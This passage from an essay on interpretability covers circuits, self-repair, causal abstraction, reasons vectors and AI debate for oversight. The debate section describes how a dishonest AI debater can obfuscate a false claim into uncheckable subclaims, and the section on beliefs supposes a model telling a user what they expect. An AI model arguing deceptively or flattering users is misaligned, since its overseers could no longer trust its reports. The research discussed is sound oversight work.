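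None of this shows that a model reasons holistically, because many texts can shape a skill that then runs in a few discrete steps. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) replaced 0.09 percent of a 1-billion-parameter model's training data with artificial math problems. The model could then solve harder problems than any it had seen, and in one case wrote out the best possible solution, which took 11 steps. The small network that climbs a tree one edge at a time also learned from many examples, and probably no single one was decisive.

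Conversely, a model could learn all hundred stylistic habits from one manual on dating letters, and then date each letter by adding up a hundred small considerations. Its answers would have holistic support even though its disposition came from a single source. So how widely influence is spread over documents is weak evidence of how many considerations a model weighs when it answers.

Researchers can connect the two questions by tracing a document's influence on a part of the model instead of on the model's answer. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) does this for interpretable units and then changes the training data to check the effect on the circuits that form. This is possible because any quantity that varies smoothly with the weights can replace log p(answer) in the formula.

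In the Dallas example, that quantity could be the activity of the "Texas" features. Documents that place Dallas in Texas should raise that activity, while lists of state capitals should mainly strengthen the later step from Texas to Austin. The shortcut from Dallas to Austin would most likely come from documents that mention both cities but not the state.

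## Limits that hold for every reconstructed graph

Better tools would solve some of the problems in the earlier cases. For instance, a more accurate transcoder would shrink the error nodes, and a more selective editing method would disturb fewer unrelated facts. Other problems would remain because they come from describing a very large computation with a small diagram and from judging what a part does by removing or replacing it.

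### What a circuit leaves out

A circuit is a set of parts of a network that together produce some behavior. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied an example that Boleda cites, in which GPT-2 small finishes a sentence with "Mary" because the other name, "John", has already occurred twice. The circuit they found contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

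To test the circuit, they knocked out every other head by replacing its output with its average on similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. They measured performance by the natural logarithm of the probability of "Mary" divided by the probability of "John", averaged over many sentences. Call this F(M) for the whole model and F(C) for the circuit alone. They then set three criteria:

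| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | F(C) is close to F(M) |
| Completeness | The two stay close when the same set of parts, K, is missing from both, whichever of the circuit's parts K contains |
| Minimality | For every part of the circuit there is some set K such that, once K is gone, losing that part as well makes a clear difference |

The whole model scored 3.56 and the circuit 3.10, or 87 percent as much. In odds, the model favored the right name by about 35 to 1 and the circuit by about 22 to 1. The researchers knocked out only attention heads and left all the MLPs running, and the model can't do the task at all without the MLPs after the first layer. So the 87 percent is not the share of the computation that the circuit contains.

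Faithfulness is also a weak test. A cruder circuit came within 0.1 of the model's score, closer than the full circuit did. It left out both several heads that help produce the right name and the heads that lower that name's score, and these omissions probably offset each other. A justification graph could match a model's confidence in the same way while omitting considerations on both sides.

Completeness is harder to test, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads, or all the heads with one function, from both the circuit and the model, the two still scored similarly. They then built up the set of removed heads one at a time, choosing heads that widened the gap between the two scores. The gap reached 3.09, nearly the size of the whole effect they were trying to explain. Every head passed the minimality test, though some changed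 the score by only about 1 percent.

The best reply is that an incomplete graph can still predict something new. This circuit relies on detecting which name occurs twice, so repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John hands something over. The model then rated the wrong name more likely 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent on the original sentences and 0.4 percent when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. They admit that someone could have thought of these passages without the circuit. An incomplete graph can therefore help people anticipate certain failures, but someone who wants to know all of a belief's grounds still can't tell whether the missing ones matter.

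How much a circuit omits also depends on the inputs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on one variant of a task can perform poorly on others. For this task, the variants include sentences with the names in another order or with a third person. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits in five models. Circuits made of large components, such as attention heads and whole MLPs, were consistent for a given task but largely the same across unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but not consistent. Preliminary results suggest that circuits made of features do not combine consistency with specificity either.

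### Parts that take over

Three of the 26 heads, the "name movers", copy the right name to the output. When the researchers knocked out all three, the score fell by only 5 percent because other heads took over. Of the eight heads with the most influence after the knockout, four had already behaved much like name movers before it, and the rest had done other things, such as copying both names equally.

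For example, suppose a network outputs "yes" if route A or route B is working. In one version both routes are always active, and in another B switches on only when A fails.

| | Both always active | B is a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | yes | yes |
| A removed | yes | yes |
| B removed | yes | yes |
| Both removed | no | no |
| Activity of B with nothing removed | on | off |

No combination of removals distinguishes the two versions. In the first version, Clouseau relied on both the hotel and the train, while in the second he relied on the hotel and would have turned to the train only if the hotel had been open. A graph of what produced his conclusion should therefore include the train only in the first version. To find out which version is right, the experimenter has to look at B before removing anything.

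Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 had learned to compensate because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found similar compensation in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda removed individual attention heads from models of several families and sizes, using general training text instead of one kind of sentence. Later parts usually made up for some of the loss, but the amount varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect.

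Some of this self-repair happens without spare arguments. Rushing and Nanda trace part of it to the last normalization step, which rescales the hidden state to a standard size. If two contributions of size 3 and 4 are at right angles, their combined size is 5, so rescaling the state to size 1 shrinks the second contribution to 0.8. If the first is removed, the second has size 1 after rescaling. The remaining evidence then appears stronger, although nothing new supports the answer. Rushing and Nanda also found small sets of neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output and cancel less of it when the head is removed.

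Researchers can partly avoid the problem of self-repair by measuring what a part contributes while everything else works normally. Wang and colleagues did this by altering a head's output only on its direct path to the prediction, so that other heads couldn't react. This shows what the head contributed, but not whether the answer needed it. Self-repair is also less of a problem for experiments that produce a specific new answer. When researchers replaced "Texas" with "California" and Haiku answered "Sacramento", no backup had preserved "Austin". Self-repair is mainly a problem when researchers conclude that a part was idle because removing it had no effect.

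### Many explanations of one small network

Even if a graph passes every test, other graphs may pass them too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. One network computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. There are several ways to compute this, such as checking that at least one input is on but not both, or checking whether only the first is on or only the second. These methods always give the same answer, but their intermediate conclusions differ.

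Looking at the neurons may not settle which method a network uses. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, and its activity equals the number that are on. The neuron represents "at least one is on" if we set the threshold between 0 and 1, or "both are on" if we set it between 1 and 2, and both readings fit its activity perfectly.

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers found 85 circuits in it that computed the function perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit's neurons could be consistently labeled as logical operations in 536 ways. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could represent their intermediate steps. Both algorithms could be matched to the network, in 159 ways in total, so that swapping in values from another input always had the effect the algorithm predicted.

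When the networks' hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. A language model is far larger than these networks but also has to do far more things, so it is hard to tell from these results how many interpretations its behavior would allow.

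Two later studies examined language models directly. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters that had different parts but were functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

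Interchangeable circuits are a minor problem for a justification graph, because if two sets of neurons can each supply "Texas", the graph still runs from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Rival explanations are a bigger problem when they contain different intermediate claims, as the two methods for "exclusive or" do.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether explanations need to be unique. On a pragmatic view, any explanation is good enough if it predicts what the network will do and lets us control it. That seems right for an engineer, but it is less satisfying for someone who asks which reasons a belief was based on, because rival graphs give different answers. Choosing the simplest graph wouldn't settle this, since simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. It would also be odd to reject a completely different account because it had one extra node.

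### When any algorithm fits any network

The number of rivals also depends on how freely researchers may translate a network's states into the steps of an algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows what happens when this translation is unrestricted. The paper examines causal abstraction, on which a network implements an algorithm if changing the network's states has the same effects as changing the corresponding steps of the algorithm. An alignment map supplies this correspondence by converting a hidden state into a new list of numbers, some of which represent a step. The experimenter replaces those numbers with ones from another input, converts the list back and lets the network finish. The map's score is the share of replacements after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

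Sutter and colleagues proved that a perfect map exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves the task, under fairly mild assumptions. Two of these are that every hidden state identifies the input that produced it, and that every possible output can be produced by some hidden state at each layer. A sufficiently complicated map can then identify the input from the hidden state, compute what the algorithm would do, and select a hidden state that makes the network give the right answer. The map itself does the algorithm's computation, much as a probe could add 36 and 59 for a model that never added them.

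Their experiments went further than the theorem. They used the same task, choosing between two names, and compared models with an algorithm that first records the order in which the names occur. With flexible maps, Pythia models with random weights scored 100 percent for matching the algorithm, although an untrained network can't do the task. With linear maps, which only multiply and add, the scores tracked the 410-million-parameter model's actual progress during training more closely, but were still sometimes higher than its score on the task.

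Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised an earlier version of this problem when they argued that, with enough freedom in the choice of mapping, almost any physical object implements almost any program. The usual reply is to restrict the mappings. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for example, defines a network's representations using only linear maps of limited strength. It also notes that the same pair of low-level and high-level models can be aligned in more than one way. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives some support to linear maps, noting that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although small networks trained on artificial tasks have done so.

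Linear maps don't remove the problem, however. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that they can link unrelated features in a way that looks like the step a researcher expected to find. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Restricting the maps further can also fail. Rotations, the narrowest class, didn't recover meaningful representations in tasks that needed more flexibility.

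Researchers can also test a map on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested one on names it hadn't seen in training, it failed, which suggests that it had memorized its examples. The Dallas experiments were also less prone to this problem than a search for the best-fitting map, because Lindsey and colleagues used features that a transcoder had learned without being trained to find states or capitals, and they fixed their labels before measuring any effects.

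### More than one set of beliefs

The same problem arises for the beliefs themselves. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, revives an argument by Quine and Donald Davidson. If a system's beliefs and goals are whatever makes the best sense of its behavior and internal organization, several incompatible sets may fit equally well. For example, a model that dates the letter to 1971 may believe that date and aim to tell the truth, or it may believe the letter is from 1965 and aim to agree with a user who expects 1971. Asking the model more questions would usually help decide between these accounts, but an interpreter can often keep either one by changing which other beliefs and goals they attribute to the model.

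According to the abstract, if the evidence doesn't fix one set of attitudes, there may be no unique sequence of thoughts for Chalmers's proposed thought logging to record, and the log's contents will depend partly on the interpreter's prior choices. We could avoid this, the abstract suggests, by rejecting the view that attitudes are a matter of best interpretation or by defending constraints strict enough to leave one interpretation. Someone who rejects that view and identifies beliefs with particular internal states still has to choose a mapping from states to claims, which raises the difficulties just described.

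Friedman and Duede (2026) raise a more practical version of the worry in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. They argue that current probes are too coarse to distinguish belief from acceptance. A belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. A lawyer, for example, might accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. Llama used the planted inverse cube law in calculations but called it false when asked to criticize it, which fits acceptance at least as well as belief.

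Friedman and Duede propose varying the evidence and the practical stakes separately and observing the model's behavior in many settings. This would rule out many interpretations, but not every one that Quine and Davidson had in mind, because the rival interpretations they describe can fit all the behavior. Friedman and Duede also warn that researchers may find their own concepts in a model. Results for the Othello network, for example, differ greatly depending on whether its board is described in terms of black and white or in terms of whose turn it is. An interpreter has to choose the vocabulary of a graph's nodes before any experiment can test the links.

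### Reasons with numerical strengths

A graph with enough weighted links can describe holistic support accurately. The letter needed only a hundred weights and an instruction to add them. But a person can't follow thousands of such links from premises to a conclusion, so the graph stops working as an argument even if every link is correct.

In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) treat each neuron as a reason with a numerical strength, without using discrete inferences. They present this as a first step toward the program Chalmers describes. Their method starts from a list of possible situations, such as a set of images with their correct labels. A neuron's reasons vector lists its activations in those situations. A high number means the neuron strongly favors that situation, and a negative number means the neuron counts against it.

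If *b* gives the probability of each situation beforehand, a reason **x** multiplies the probability of situation *k* by e^(*x*ₖ), and the results are then rescaled to sum to 1. The strength of the reason for a claim is

½ ln (odds of the claim afterwards / odds of the claim beforehand),

or half the change in log-odds. To combine several neurons, one adds their vectors. For the letter, with just two situations, "before the changeover" and "after", each habit could be the vector (−0.025, 0.025). Adding a hundred of them gives (−2.5, 2.5), which raises the log-odds by 5 and the probability from 0.5 to 0.993.

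With more situations, strengths don't simply add. Suppose the letter is equally likely to come from the 1950s, 60s, 70s or 80s, and the claim is that it dates from 1970 or later. A reason that adds 2 to the 1970s alone has a strength of 0.72, as does one that adds 2 to the 1980s alone, and together they have a strength of 1.00. Two reasons that each add 2 to the 1970s have a combined strength of 1.66. The total therefore can't be calculated from the separate strengths alone, but it can be calculated from the vectors. Pollock denied that separate reasons for a conclusion add up. In this system they can, because their vectors add, and each vector still shows what its reason favors.

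The most direct test used LeNet, a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Hornischer and Leitgeb used 1,024 images to calculate how strongly each neuron in one hidden layer supported each digit. They then showed the network images of a given digit and reversed the 20 neurons that counted most strongly against it, setting each to its mean minus three times its current activation. The network changed its answer every time for every digit except the digit 1. In the opposite test, they showed it images of other digits and reversed the 20 neurons that most strongly supported a target digit. This test is harder because the network has to give one particular wrong answer, the target digit. It did so about 60 percent of the time for seven of the ten digits and less reliably for 3, 4 and 9.

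So the strengths have some bearing on what the network does. But the method calculates them from when a neuron is active, not from its effect on later layers, and a neuron could support "3" very strongly by this measure even if it had no effect on the rest of the network. Without the interventions, the strengths have the same weakness as a probe's results. The interventions also push neurons well away from their ordinary values, as the ones in Haiku did. Hornischer and Leitgeb also apply the method to language models, and interpret a group of five neurons as supporting the claim that a text has a positive sentiment. They report that networks trained to have stronger reasons became more robust and fair.

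Checking may still be possible without discrete steps. If each of the letter's hundred habits matters about equally, a person can check ten at random and estimate the total. But in a hundred-step proof with one false step, checking ten random steps would miss the error 90 percent of the time.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

People who oversee AI systems may have to rely on arguments too long to read in full. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a solution. One AI system breaks its claim into subclaims, an opponent challenges one of them, and they repeat this until the dispute is small enough for a human to judge. A dishonest debater can exploit this format by dividing an easy question into subclaims that are too hard to check. This obfuscated arguments problem also arose unplanned in earlier debate experiments.

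Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate it with prime numbers. Suppose a very large number is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and says that each contains no factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these subclaims is false, but neither knows which. The opponent has to guess, and the dishonest debater divides the chosen range again. If only one subclaim is false each time, an opponent who guesses at random has a one in a thousand chance of picking the false subclaim three times in a row.

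Their proposal changes the opponent's task. One system, the prover, still supplies the subclaims, but the other, the estimator, only gives probabilities for them. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. It earns a reward in proportion to the error if it is right about the direction, and loses by the same rule if it is wrong. Humans decide the last round.

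In the example about primes, the estimator can give each range a 90 percent chance of containing no factor, while remaining certain that at least one range contains a factor. The prover picks a range and says that 90 percent is too low. If it is guessing and just one range contains a factor, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages to zero. The estimator no longer has to find the flaw, because the prover can't gain on average from an argument whose flaw neither of them can locate.

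Some correct arguments lose too. To guarantee that an honest prover can win, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require its argument to be stable. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most ρε of changing, for some small number ρ. In their example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the argument concludes that most of the studies find this. To overturn that conclusion, a quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4. The table applies the same calculation to two other arguments, with ε at 1 percent.

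| Argument | ρ | Highest chance that the conclusion fails |
|---|---|---|
| A hundred steps, all necessary | 100 | 100% |
| Two thirds of studies favor the drug | 4 | 4% |
| A hundred habits of style, any 59 of them enough | 2.4 | 2.4% |

By this standard, holistic support is easier to oversee than a long chain of steps, contrary to the usual view that a person can check a step-wise argument but not a holistic one. But the protocol can't handle a hundred considerations at once. In the researchers' analysis, the estimator's effort grows about eightfold with each subclaim added to a round, because it has to account for every combination of true and false answers. Somebody would have to group the habits into a few intermediate claims, such as "the writer is informal", which would bring back some of the steps.

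The results are also purely theoretical. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but training would still have to produce it. A 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest sending mathematical subclaims, which often depend on every step, to a program that verifies formal proofs, and using debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

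Even a debate that worked perfectly would test only a logical reconstruction. If Haiku had to defend the answer 95, it could win by adding the ones and carrying the 1, even though it had found the answer another way.
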